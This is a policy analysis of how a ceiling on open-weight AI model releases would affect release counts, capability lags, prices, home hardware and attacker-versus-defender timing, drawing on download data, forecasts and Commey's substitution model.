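A ceiling could reduce the number of releases most by leading developers to give up large runs. Moonshot and similar developers train large models because users and investors notice whoever is in the lead, and a ceiling would take away much of that reward. One large run can also produce several releases, as Z.ai's have, so abandoning a run can eliminate more than one release. But the money for a run of Kimi K3's size would pay for at least three of GLM-5.3-Flash's size, so a developer that stayed in business could publish more small models than before.

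If publication moves to another country, the worldwide number of releases stays about the same and only the national totals change. Users have followed such moves quickly. Lambert and Brand describe Europe leading in downloads after ChatGPT came out, because of Mistral's models, followed by the United States with Llama 3 and then China. Chinese models' share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter rose from 2.8% to over 70% in 14 months. No ban caused these shifts, so they show only that users will switch to another country's models when better ones appear there.

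Developers would crowd at the limit only if the ceiling were fixed, because reaching a given level of capability gets cheaper as methods improve. If training becomes 2.5 times as efficient each year, as Moonshot reports for the year between K2 and K3, a model that costs $30 million to train now would cost about $12 million a year later and about $5 million the year after that. More and more developers could then afford to train a model at the limit, but none could publish a better one, so they would have to compete on price, speed or speciality.

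Nobody seems to have studied crowding under an actual ceiling, but limits on computer memory are a rough comparison. Lambert and Brand attribute the standard model sizes of 32 billion and 70 billion parameters to popular hardware. Another cluster, at 7 to 9 billion parameters, accounts for a third of the downloads they track. The ten most downloaded models in that range all come from Alibaba, Meta or Mistral. Above 250 billion parameters, where fewer developers can compete, the top ten come from five developers.

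Crowding could therefore produce many releases that hardly anyone uses. The number of releases would look healthy for a year or two, until the developers without users ran out of money.

### American companies with closed flagships

Google and OpenAI already keep their best models closed and publish small ones, as they might under a ceiling. No annual count of notable open-weight releases by company exists, so release dates and downloads have to serve as proxies.

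Google and OpenAI have very different records. Google published Gemma 2 in July 2024, Gemma 3 in March 2025 and Gemma 4 by mid-2026, or roughly one new family a year. OpenAI went almost six years without publishing even a smaller open-weight substitute for its frontier language models, between GPT-2 and the two gpt-oss models of August 2025, according to the annual review State of AI (not the OpenRouter study of the same name).

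Nvidia is only loosely comparable, because it sells chips and has no closed flagship model to protect. It still publishes models well below the frontier. Lambert and Brand count 30.7 million downloads of its models between August 2025 and late March 2026.

American open-weight models as a whole gained users while the best American models stayed closed. The shares below are calculated from Lambert and Brand's totals, which count all downloads since November 2023.

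| Developer's home | Downloads by March 2025 | Downloads by March 2026 | Share of total, 2025 | Share of total, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 177 million | 723 million | 52% | 35% |
| China | 97 million | 1,150 million | 29% | 56% |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million | 19% | 8% |

American downloads quadrupled, but Chinese downloads grew nearly twelvefold. Small models account for most of both. About three quarters of the downloads Lambert and Brand track are of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, partly because automated software fetches them repeatedly. A cloud company that downloads a large model and serves it to millions of people adds only one download to the total.

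To correct for size, Lambert and Brand divide a model's downloads by those of the tenth-ranked model in its size class at the same age. By that measure, gpt-oss-120b scored 19 after a week and 20 after six months. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super scored 17 after a week and 11 after two months. DeepSeek V3.2, a stronger kind of model in a larger size class, never reached 1. A company can therefore keep its best model closed and still publish a model that is among the most popular in its size class, although both American models faced few strong rivals in theirs.

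Repository counts on Hugging Face also show that American companies are still publishing. AI World, which discloses a tie to Nvidia, lists Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia among the largest contributors in the first half of 2026. It counts only repositories with at least 500 downloads or 10 likes, but it includes datasets and adapted copies of existing models, so the figures are a poor measure of new releases.

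### Meta before and after it closed its best model

Meta is the one large developer that went from publishing its best model to withholding it and back again, all within two years.

| Period | Open-weight models in Meta's main families |
|---|---|
| April 2024 to April 2025 | Llama 3, 3.1, 3.2, 3.3 and 4 |
| May 2025 to July 2026 | None |
| August to October 2026 | Muse Glimmer, Muse Spark Open |

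Going by this table, closing the best model did not reduce the number of releases. Meta's open-weight releases stopped about a year before it launched Muse Spark as a closed model in spring 2026. *Life After Llama*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI, describes Muse Spark as Meta's first AI model in a year, so Meta released no closed models in that time either. It was rebuilding its AI research under a new division, Superintelligence Labs, which was nine months old when Muse Spark came out.

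Meta resumed open-weight releases while its flagship was still closed. It launched Muse Spark 1.2 on 5 August (Willison, *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*, 2026). Five days later it published Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Muse (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). The same day it promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which it released as Muse Spark Open on 15 October, 71 days after the launch. Meta thus first published a smaller model in place of its flagship and then, within ten weeks, the flagship itself.

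In the analyst's note *Meta Reopens Its Models*, Patience (2026) interprets Meta's return to open weights as a way to reach people through hardware the company doesn't control. Alongside the return, Meta announced a list of requests to Washington and an independent board to oversee model releases. If the board has real power to refuse releases, it could become Meta's own ceiling, though it has no refusals on record so far.

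Llama's total downloads rose from 324 million in September 2025 to 476 million in March 2026, or about 25 million a month, long after its releases had stopped. On OpenRouter, Llama's share of open-model tokens fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. OpenRouter's data cover only the ten most used open models each month, so zero means that no Llama model was in the top ten. Llama's share of newly adapted models fell more slowly, from 44% in August 2024 to 11% in February 2026.

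If a ceiling did cut releases, hosted use would probably show the effect within months. Downloads might hide it for more than a year.

### Why these cases may be too reassuring

Google, OpenAI and Meta could keep a model closed while it was most valuable to them and publish when that suited them, and their closed models or advertising paid for the small models they published. Moonshot wouldn't have that choice for models above the ceiling, and it has much less money and no advertising business. It could still sell hosted access to those models, as OpenAI does, but to far fewer customers. OpenAI went almost six years without publishing an open-weight language model while it sold access to its closed ones.

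The companies also closed their models while rivals remained free to publish. When Llama stalled, its users moved to DeepSeek and Xiaomi, and developers looking for a strong open model hardly noticed the gap. State of AI suggests that American companies publish weights partly because they may otherwise lose developers to models built elsewhere. Under a ceiling that applied to everyone, this competition would still push companies to publish models below the limit, but not above it, where no rival could fill the gap.

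Under a ceiling on publication, developers could probably still distil small models from large unpublished ones, as Google and Meta do. A ceiling on training would prevent them from building those large models too.

### With and without a ceiling

The table compares a world without a ceiling to one with a ceiling that binds every developer. Its entries are inferences from the cases above, not measurements or published forecasts.

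| | No ceiling | Moving ceiling | Fixed ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of releases | About one notable release every two days, as in 2026, while funding lasts | About the same after a short dip | The same or higher at first, then probably lower |
| Best open-weight capability | Follows closed models at the current lag | Rises with the frontier, but stays at least as far behind as the rule requires | Stops at the limit |
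| Release delay | Two weeks for most Chinese models, often 100 days or more for American ones | Longer for models above the limit | Unchanged for models below the limit; models above it never come out |

The number of releases under a fixed ceiling is the least certain entry. It depends on whether developers who stop training large models switch to small ones or leave the business, a choice none of the American companies had to make. The fall would also be gradual, because a fixed ceiling set at the level of the best open-weight model would stop very few releases in its first months, when most developers are still below it, and more each year as ordinary models reached it.

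Real rules may fall between the two kinds. In *6 months to live for open models*, Lambert (2026) predicted in July that any American capability threshold would rise over time, but probably far more slowly for open models than for closed ones. If closed models gained two points a month on some test and the ceiling rose by one, the ceiling would fall another six months behind the frontier every year. The delay would be tolerable for developers at first, but after a few years the ceiling would behave almost like a fixed one.

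### Lambert's argument that one country's ban would fail

Lambert doubts that any single government could impose either kind of ceiling. In the mid-2026 list of bets on Interconnects, Lambert reasons that training a near-frontier model costs little compared with deploying it at scale. If the United States banned open models above some amount of training compute, another state would eventually train and publish such a model, which would enter the American market "with less oversight". In July Lambert added that a ban would also fail as a safety measure, because criminals could easily use the banned model if China still allowed it. In this view, only a global agreement could impose a ceiling, and the world is not close to one.

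The argument depends on somebody still being able to afford training. The final run is affordable, since even Kimi K3's probably cost tens of millions of dollars. But Artzi objects that the exploration before such a run is also expensive, and that if the claims about distillation are true, open models are largely "hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp". A state without that help would have to pay for a whole research programme.

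The comparison with deployment costs is also weaker than it seems, because a state that published the weights would pay for the training and leave most of the revenue to the hosts. If Chinese developers run short of money, as Lambert expects, governments would have to supply most of the replacement models. Lambert expects governments to become more interested in open models because they don't want to rely on one or a few companies for powerful AI.

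A state might also train a strong model and not release it. The ability to train one doesn't give a government a reason to share it with rivals, and the reasons that led Washington to a ban could also apply in Beijing. Lambert describes China as "very risk-sensitive" and notes that Z.ai, as a listed company, has to consider its share price. Since then, DeepSeek has given itself a way to withhold weights, and China's draft export controls could give the government one too.

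Most businesses use the largest models through cloud companies, so a ban enforced on hosts would greatly reduce ordinary American use but do little to stop a well-funded attacker abroad. This supports Lambert's complaint about who a ban would hurt. It also weakens the claim that banned models would enter the market anyway, at least for the largest models.

An agreement would mainly need the United States and China. Of the 24 main developers that Lambert and Brand assign to a region, 13 are Chinese, 9 American and 2 European. Similar rules in the two countries would cover nearly all of them, and the governments could adopt these rules without a treaty. But neither shows much sign of doing so. The American government shelved its restrictions in the summer, and the Chinese government says it wants open releases to continue.

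Other countries could take over if both did restrict their developers. But Lambert predicts only that this would happen eventually. A replacement that arrived two years later would confirm the prediction and still give defenders two years to prepare, which is what many supporters of a ceiling want.

Lambert is probably right about the number of releases. Eight of Raschka's ten releases came from Chinese developers, so an American ban that stopped every American release above the limit would hardly change the worldwide total. The argument is weaker for the most capable models, because only a few developers can make them and most of those answer to one of two governments.

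### Published forecasts

Lambert's essay of 12 July 2026 also contains the most specific forecast of a ceiling. It predicted that the US government would most likely ban, or delay indefinitely, any open-weight model meaningfully more capable than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2 within six months, or by about 12 January 2027. A month earlier, Interconnects' *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* had warned only that such a ban might follow the order against Anthropic.

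By early December there was still no ban. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which ranked second on Artificial Analysis's index at launch, was probably above Lambert's threshold, and Moonshot published its weights without interference. The House committee chairs' November recommendations are closer to the narrower plan Lambert had heard about in July, an executive order that would probably affect only Chinese models and government use.

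Lambert also said an American company could defuse the pressure for a ban by publishing a model about as capable as the Chinese ones. Lambert urged Microsoft and Meta to do so, though with "less faith in Meta". Meta published Muse Spark Open three months later. But on 3 December the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 84 days further behind the frontier than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Two publications had forecast that American companies would become more open. In late 2025, State of AI predicted that a major AI company would release, or commit to releasing, an open-weight model at or near the frontier. Meta's release probably fulfils that prediction, depending on how "near the frontier" is defined. At the start of 2026, Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* (2026) cited the strength of gpt-oss as a sign that the United States "could very well have the smartest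 open models again" that year. With less than four weeks of the year left, Chinese developers still have the best open model.

In the mid-2026 list, Lambert also expects American open models to start slowly regaining ground in adoption from early 2027, though it is too early to check this forecast. Lambert bases it on Google's Gemma 4, Nvidia's Nemotron and Arcee's models. All of these are well short of the frontier, so a ceiling near the level of today's best open-weight models would not stop them from gaining users.

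## How would a ceiling change how fast capabilities reach users?

Even if a ceiling left the number of releases unchanged, people could wait longer for each new ability. New abilities currently spread in a rough order. A closed model has the ability first. An open-weight model catches up some months later, hosting companies sell access to it within days, and eventually a model small enough for one machine can do the same work. A ceiling would delay or block the open-weight model. How soon users noticed would depend on whether they rent large models or run small ones.

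### From a closed model to cheap hosting

Open-weight models have trailed closed ones by about four months on average in 2026, and by eight to ten months on private tests. SemiAnalysis thinks open-weight developers are catching up faster, and describes the time they take as halving with each era of language models. It divides that history into three eras and measures how long these developers took to match the first strong closed model of each. They took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which SemiAnalysis treats as the start of the current era of AI agents.

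That trend has only three points, and the last depends on which model counts as the first of its era. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and open-weight models took six months to pass it. A model can also match another's score without being as good a product. SemiAnalysis gives Kimi K3 a higher combined score than Claude Fable 5, but its staff prefer Fable for daily work.

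Companies start hosting open-weight models almost as soon as the weights are released. According to *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor*, an article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, more than 40 companies sell DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash through OpenRouter, at about $0.65 per million output tokens. Moonshot charged $15 for the same amount of output from Kimi K3 at launch. In one week of late 2026, V4.1 Flash handled 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, more than the next nine models combined.

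Customers also switch quickly. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* (2026) reports Vercel's finding that use of a typical model peaks within four weeks of launch, then halves about every six weeks. On Vercel's gateway, open-weight models went from a small share of the traffic to most of it in about nine months. The traffic figures for April to July come from Vercel, the August figure from Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026), and the other two from Banyan Hill's *AI's 80% Reversal*.

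| Period | Open-weight share of tokens on Vercel's gateway |
|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 7% |
| April 2026 | 11% |
| June 2026 | 29% |
| July 2026 | 36% |
| August 2026 | 56% |
| September 2026 | 71% |

Most of this growth came after June, when GLM-5.2 and then Kimi K3 appeared. In August the average price per token on the gateway fell by 23.2%.

OpenRouter's traffic changed in a similar way. Closed models had about 70% of traffic in 2025, according to ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* (2025). Chinese open-weight models averaged 13% that year, up from 1.2% in late 2024, and peaked at nearly 30%. UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* (2026) cites a tracker that put Chinese developers, whose most popular models are mostly open-weight, at 73% of OpenRouter's tokens in the latest week as of 3 December 2026, compared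 with 19% for American developers.

These shares exaggerate how many people use open-weight models. OnlyCFO reports that by late September software agents accounted for about 131 trillion tokens a week on OpenRouter and human users for 18 trillion. An agent resends the whole history of its task at every step, so one busy programmer can use more tokens than thousands of people with ordinary questions. OpenRouter is also a small part of the market. Fireworks, a single hosting company, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August, and all of OpenRouter handled about 23 trillion a day in September.

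American models had 81% of the market for AI app downloads in the third quarter of 2026, according to an analysis by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, cited by UA.News. Many people who download an app never choose a model. They would notice a ceiling only indirectly, if the companies behind their apps had built on open weights or faced less competition from them.

### How fast prices fall

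The price of a fixed level of ability is the best measure of how affordable that ability has become. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which combines Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI data on the cost of running benchmarks, found that for frontier models the price of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. Epoch AI had found a drop of more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, or at least a little over threefold a year, with large differences between tasks.

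The average price that customers pay per token has also fallen, but the drop overstates how much cheaper a given ability has become. UA.News reports that between early January and mid-November 2026, paid tokens on OpenRouter rose 44-fold while spending rose 7.6-fold, so the average price fell by 83%. Part of the drop came from customers choosing cheaper models, and part came from caching, in which a host stores text it has already processed and charges much less to reuse it. Agents benefit most from caching because they send so much of the same text repeatedly. OnlyCFO reports that reused text makes up 88% of agent traffic on models launched in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 55% on models launched in spring 2025.

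Businesses outside the routing services pay more. Fortune (2026) reports that American businesses paid 68 cents per million tokens in September, down 41% from $1.15 in March, according to Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending. That is almost five times the average on OpenRouter in the same month. Frontier models' share of these businesses' usage fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September. If these firms are typical, cheap open-weight models are reaching ordinary businesses, but more slowly than they reach developers who can switch models with a line of code.

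### What one machine can run

In August 2025 Epoch AI found that one top gaming graphics card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 at just under $2,500, could run models as good as the best closed ones of six to twelve months earlier. EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model from the South Korean company LG, scored 74% on the GPQA science questions in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%. Epoch AI warned that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks.

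Epoch AI has published newer estimates for open-weight models of any size, but doesn't seem to have repeated the one for home hardware. The closest thing to an update is *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), an article by a member of Hugging Face's community. The article tracks the best open-weight model that would run at a usable speed on the most expensive MacBook Pro, which had 128 gigabytes of memory throughout. The best such model scored 10 on Artificial Analysis's index in May 2024, 33 in October 2025 and 47 in May 2026.

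Since the hardware hardly changed, nearly all of the gain came from the models. Mixtures of experts helped because a laptop's speed depends mainly on how many parameters it reads per token. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, it reads only about 5 billion of the model's 117 billion. Compression helped too. Volunteers shrank DeepSeek's V4 Flash to 80.8 gigabytes by storing most of its weights at about two bits each. Small models also improved. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B scored 46, one point below V4 Flash, and takes up 15 gigabytes when compressed, which would fit on a gaming card.

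The improvement is real, but the article's measurements and forecast are too flawed to extrapolate from. The best score falls from 16 to 14 between October 2024 and March 2025, which shouldn't be possible, because the older model still ran on the same laptop. The scores are also for the full models, and the author estimates that compression usually lowers them by one to three points, and by somewhat more for V4 Flash. The author derives a doubling time of 10.7 months and predicts a score of about 75 by May 2027, but that doubling time would give 102, on an index that stops at 100.

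How far home users trail the frontier is therefore uncertain. Osman (2026), the founder of a company that works on local AI, forecast in the talk *The Desktop Frontier* that one RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. GLM-5.2 was more than three months behind the best closed models when it came out, so home users would wait about 21 months in total, nearly twice the upper end of Epoch AI's range. Osman has an interest in being optimistic about home hardware, which makes the longer estimate more credible.

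### Why downloading Kimi K3 isn't enough

The largest open-weight models don't run on home hardware. Kimi K3 uses only a small fraction of its parameters for each token, but different tokens use different ones, so the machines have to keep all of them in memory. Moonshot already stores most of the weights at four bits each, and they still take up 1.56 terabytes. Fitting them into a laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory would mean compressing them to less than half a bit per parameter, several times tighter than the compression used for V4 Flash. The weights alone would fill more than 45 gaming cards with 32 gigabytes of memory each.

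The chipmaker AMD (2026) got K3 running on eight of its MI355X data-centre chips on the day the weights came out. The weights took up about 191 of the 288 gigabytes of memory on each chip, and AMD calculated that a single conversation of a million tokens would need another 14. AMD checked the setup with 1,319 school mathematics problems and a much shorter limit on conversation length, and made no claims about its speed. For real use, Moonshot recommends groups of 64 or more accelerators with fast connections between them.

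A large company or a national laboratory can manage that. Nearly everyone else who uses K3 rents it, so publishing the weights matters to them because it lets many companies compete to sell the model.

People at home can also benefit indirectly, because developers can distil a large open-weight model into smaller ones that fit on a home computer, as DeepSeek did with R1. K3's capabilities may reach them this way, a year or more later and in a weaker form.

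### How long each rule makes people wait

Suppose a closed model gains some ability in month 0. An open-weight developer finishes a large model with the same ability in month 4, and somebody gets a model with that ability running on a gaming card in month 12, the upper end of Epoch AI's range. The example is invented, but its four-month lag is close to the 2026 average. The table shows when people could download each model under different rules.

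| Rule | Large open-weight model | Model for one gaming card |
|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | Month 4 | Month 12 |
| Weights may match the best closed model but not exceed it | Month 4 | Month 12 |
| Weights may come out six months after the first closed model with the same ability | Month 6 | Month 12 |
| Weights may come out six months after the developer finishes the model | Month 10 | Month 12 or 18 |
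| Fixed ceiling just below this ability | Never | Never |

A ceiling at the level of the best closed model adds no delay here. By month 4 the closed developers have released better models, so the open-weight model is below the limit when its developer finishes it. As with DeepSeek's L3, delays would begin if closed developers stopped releasing better models.

Two rules that both sound like "wait six months" differ by four months. If *L* is the number of months an open-weight developer needs to catch up and *W* is the required wait, the lag becomes

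lag = the larger of *L* and *W*, if the wait starts with the closed release

lag = *L* + *W*, if it starts when the open-weight model is finished

Starting from the closed release gives a lag of six months and starting from completion gives ten.

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by six to seven months in hacking, the area that worries governments, so a six-month wait counted from the closed release would hardly ever delay a model because of its hacking ability. In coding, which people use open-weight models for most, the lag is one or two months by Dborin's figures, so the same rule would add four or five months. A regulator could fix this mismatch by setting a separate wait for each ability, which is more complicated but probably worth it.

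The same six-month rule would also add more delay if open-weight developers kept catching up faster. If SemiAnalysis is right that the next catch-up will take half as long as the last, *L* falls to about 2.4 months, and the rule adds 3.6 months instead of 1.2.

Counting the wait from a model's completion avoids both problems but creates others. The developer decides when to call a model finished, and outsiders can't easily check. A finished model can also be trained further, as when Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by giving GLM-5.2 one more month of post-training. If extra training restarted the wait, developers would have a reason to stop improving a model so they could publish it sooner. If it didn't, they could start the wait with an unfinished model and publish a much stronger one six months later.

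Home users with a gaming card (the last column) are less affected. If the wait starts with the closed release, it is over by month 12, so they lose nothing. If it starts at completion, the effect depends on whether the rule covers a small model whose abilities people can already download in a larger one. A strict rule would hold the small model until month 18, which would protect nobody, because the larger one came out in month 10.

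Under a fixed ceiling, by contrast, the lag keeps growing. When the best open-weight model reaches the limit, it is four months behind the closed model that first got there. The lag then grows by a month every month, reaching 16 months after a year and 28 after two. If closed models kept improving as fast as they did between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, the gap would be about 15 ECI points after a year at the limit, nearly twice the difference between those two models.

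Home users would feel a fixed ceiling later than everyone else. In the example, small models would keep improving until they reached the limit in month 12, eight months after the largest open-weight models. This assumes someone can still make better small models. Small developers often learn from other companies' large open-weight models, and if the best large models stayed private, only their owners could distil them.

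The wait also costs customers money. If open weights were responsible for the whole five- to tenfold annual fall in the price of a given ability, a two-month delay would leave customers paying 1.3 to 1.5 times as much at any moment, and a six-month delay 2.2 to 3.2 times as much. The actual increase would be smaller because better hardware and training methods also lower prices, and, according to OnlyCFO, OpenAI and Anthropic have both released much cheaper models for routine work in recent months.

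Much of the traffic would barely change. OnlyCFO lists classification, extraction, coding subtasks and individual agent steps as the work that has moved to open-weight models. Models well below any likely ceiling can do most of that work, and hosts would keep competing to sell it. Customers who moved difficult work to K3 or GLM-5.2 to save money have the most to lose, because they would have to keep paying closed developers until the wait ended or, under a fixed ceiling, indefinitely.

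When users switch models quickly, a delay also costs the open-weight developer more. With a half-life of six weeks, use of a model falls to about a twentieth of its peak after six months. A developer that had to wait that long to release a model would be competing with closed models at least one generation newer. Its hosting revenue would suffer even if the model were as good as people had expected when training ended.

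### Who would actually have to wait?

The example treats every user alike, but the safety case for a ceiling depends on delaying some people more than others. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this mathematically, comparing well-resourced attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, with a scattered population of defenders. When a developer withholds a model, both groups look for an adequate substitute. They might develop or steal one, distil a hosted model, buy access through a middleman or use a rival's release. Attackers may be better at most of these, in which case withholding delays defenders more.

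In the model, each group finds a substitute at a constant average rate λ per year. The expected wait is then 1/λ years, and the chance of having found one by time *t* is 1 − e^(−λ*t*). If the developer publishes the weights, everyone has the model at once. Publication therefore adds only what a group would still have lacked:

capability added = *q* × e^(−λ*t*)

Here *q* is how useful the model is to that group. The table uses Commey's baseline rates and sets *q* to 1 for both groups.

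| | Capable attackers | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed rate of finding a substitute | 0.95 a year | 0.70 a year |
| Expected wait if the weights stay private | 1.05 years | 1.43 years |
| Chance of having a substitute after one year | 61% | 50% |
| Capability that publication adds after one year | 0.39 | 0.50 |

On these numbers, withholding a model makes defenders wait about four and a half months longer than attackers, and publishing it helps defenders more. But Commey assumed the rates rather than measuring them, and labels them illustrative. Nobody knows how long either group really takes to find a substitute. If defenders found substitutes faster than attackers, publication would help attackers more under the same formula.

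The ranking is fragile even with these rates. In Commey's baseline, the model is slightly more useful to attackers (*q* = 1.10) than to defenders (*q* = 0.95). After one year, publication adds nearly as much for attackers (0.43) as for defenders (0.47). Over periods shorter than about seven months, it adds more for attackers.

Commey's rates also look slow for 2026, since they are meant to cover every route, including releases by rivals. If a rival's open-weight model matched a withheld one after four months on average, the rate would be 3 a year for anyone able to use it, and after a year publication would add only about 0.05 for either attackers or defenders. A company that withholds a model while its rivals keep publishing therefore delays nobody for long. Commey's slower rates better fit a ceiling that binds every developer, because rivals could not publish a matching model either. A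 rival's release also reaches attackers and defenders on the same day, but Commey's model assumes their waits are independent, and Commey acknowledges that it leaves out such shared events.

Casual misuse can reverse the result more decisively. Commey separates out people who would misuse an easily available model but wouldn't look for a substitute. Their rate is close to zero, so publication gives them almost the whole unit of capability, twice what defenders gain in the table. Whether that outweighs the defenders' gain depends on how many such people there are and how much harm each can do with the model. Built-in safeguards help even though skilled users can remove them, because many casual users won't bother.

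The price of an attack affects how large this group is. Commey reproduces AISI's estimates of the cost of running a model for 100 million tokens on a simulated network attack, at the developers' advertised prices. Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 costs roughly $85, GLM-5.2 $46 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro $1.19. These figures leave out the operator's time and the cost of gaining access to a real target, and V4 Pro is less capable than the other models, but almost anyone could afford $1.19.

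The result can also reverse because nobody can recall copied weights, which Commey models as a one-time penalty for publishing. If the penalty is large enough, withholding is the better choice however quickly attackers find substitutes. Commey takes the penalty as an input and doesn't estimate it, so the model can't settle the disagreement over whether a catastrophe is plausible.

Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of values to see how much the result depends on the assumptions. Publishing weights with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, giving selected defenders early access before publication in 31.3%, keeping the model hosted in 18.3%, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These are shares of invented cases, not probabilities. Hosting was best in 7.7% of cases when Commey narrowed the ranges of values and in 32.3% when Commey widened them. Casual misuse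 had the clearest effect. Hosting was best in 2.5% of cases when casual misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range and in 38.2% when it was in the highest.

A moving ceiling is closest to the policy that lets defenders go first, provided the developer gives them access during the wait. Under Commey's baseline values, that policy scored best, slightly ahead of immediate publication with safeguards. A fixed ceiling is closer to permanent hosting, which came third of the four policies. The best head start was 1.72 years, but that is close to the two-year maximum Commey allowed, and Commey warns against reading it as a recommendation.

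The head start only works if defenders use it. Commey's formula for the chance that a defender puts protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the weights come out is

chance = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, λ is the attackers' rate of finding a substitute and τ is the length of the wait in years. With Commey's baseline of μ = 2.5, a six-month head start succeeds 60% of the time. The two extra months that a six-month wait adds when it starts with the closed release succeed only 32% of the time. A wait during which nobody gives defenders access protects only those who find another way to prepare.

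Fast attackers are a problem for this kind of head start. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 turned public Firefox security fixes that hadn't yet reached users into working attacks for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The defenders had already written the fixes, and the danger came from the time they took to reach people's computers. A ceiling low enough to keep models like GLM-5.3 private would have denied attackers this tool, at least until they found another. If the ceiling allowed such models, how quickly defenders deploy fixes would matter more than the exact length of the wait.

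### What renting a model can replace

Under most proposals, including DeepSeek's own policy, developers could still offer a model above the ceiling as a hosted service. For many customers that is nearly as good, because anyone without dozens of data-centre chips would have rented K3 anyway, and the best closed models are stronger than any open-weight one. A company that only needs a capable model to answer its requests would still have one, though with somewhat less price competition.

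The privacy of running a model in-house is harder to replace. OnlyCFO reports that models accounting for 93% of the tokens on OpenRouter are available from hosts that offer not to keep customers' data. That is good enough for many businesses, but the data still leave the customer's machines, and the customer has to trust the promise. Banyan Hill gives the example of health care, where researchers often work with sensitive records and value keeping them in-house.

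A ceiling could weaken even contractual privacy for users of Chinese models. American companies host these models, so customers can use them without sending data to China. If a Chinese developer sold a model only through its own service, an American firm would have to send its data to that developer, use an older open-weight model or pay for a closed American one. Many would probably choose the last, so a Chinese ceiling could help American closed developers most.

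Defenders sometimes need a model they can run themselves, as the attack on Hugging Face in July showed. The company ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker without sharing the evidence with an outside model provider. Commey suggests two substitutes for published weights in such emergencies. An organisation could keep a vetted model on its own machines, which the developer needn't publish, or a provider could offer a mode that lets identified responders past the usual refusals. Either could work for models above a ceiling, but somebody would have to arrange it before the attack.

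Users would also lose the freedom to adapt the most capable models. A provider can let customers train a hosted model on their own examples, but it decides which changes to allow and can withdraw the result. People can adapt published weights without these limits, and many do. BestHub's *Chinese LLMs Surge Ahead* (2026) reports more than 200,000 models built on Qwen, and credits Stanford HAI with finding that 63% of newly fine-tuned models start from Chinese ones. BestHub is a weak source, and most of those models probably have few users, but Lambert and Brand's figures also show people moving away from Llama as a starting point.

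A ceiling would affect people who adapt models later than people who rent them, and for longer. Adapters can start only when the weights come out, so a six-month delay in publication delays their work by six months. Under a fixed ceiling, they would keep improving models that started from the same level of capability. That would soon matter for general ability, but it might not matter for years in narrow tasks such as sorting documents, where a small specialised model is often enough.

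Independence from the provider is the one thing that hosting can't supply at all. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, customers lost both models and could not keep a copy. Users of a widely hosted open-weight model can move to another host, and OpenRouter makes that switch automatically when a request fails. In samples of 60 million requests from early October, 92.8% succeeded with the first host and 96.9% after OpenRouter tried others. During one capacity shortage, the 15 worst-affected providers completed as few as 18% of the requests sent to them, while OpenRouter still completed 97.3%.

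Under a ceiling, people could keep using the models they have already downloaded, because nobody could switch those off. With a moving ceiling, a firm that insists on controlling its own model would get new capabilities some months late and could plan around the delay. A fixed ceiling would leave the firm a little further behind every month, until it had to decide whether control was still worth the lost capability.
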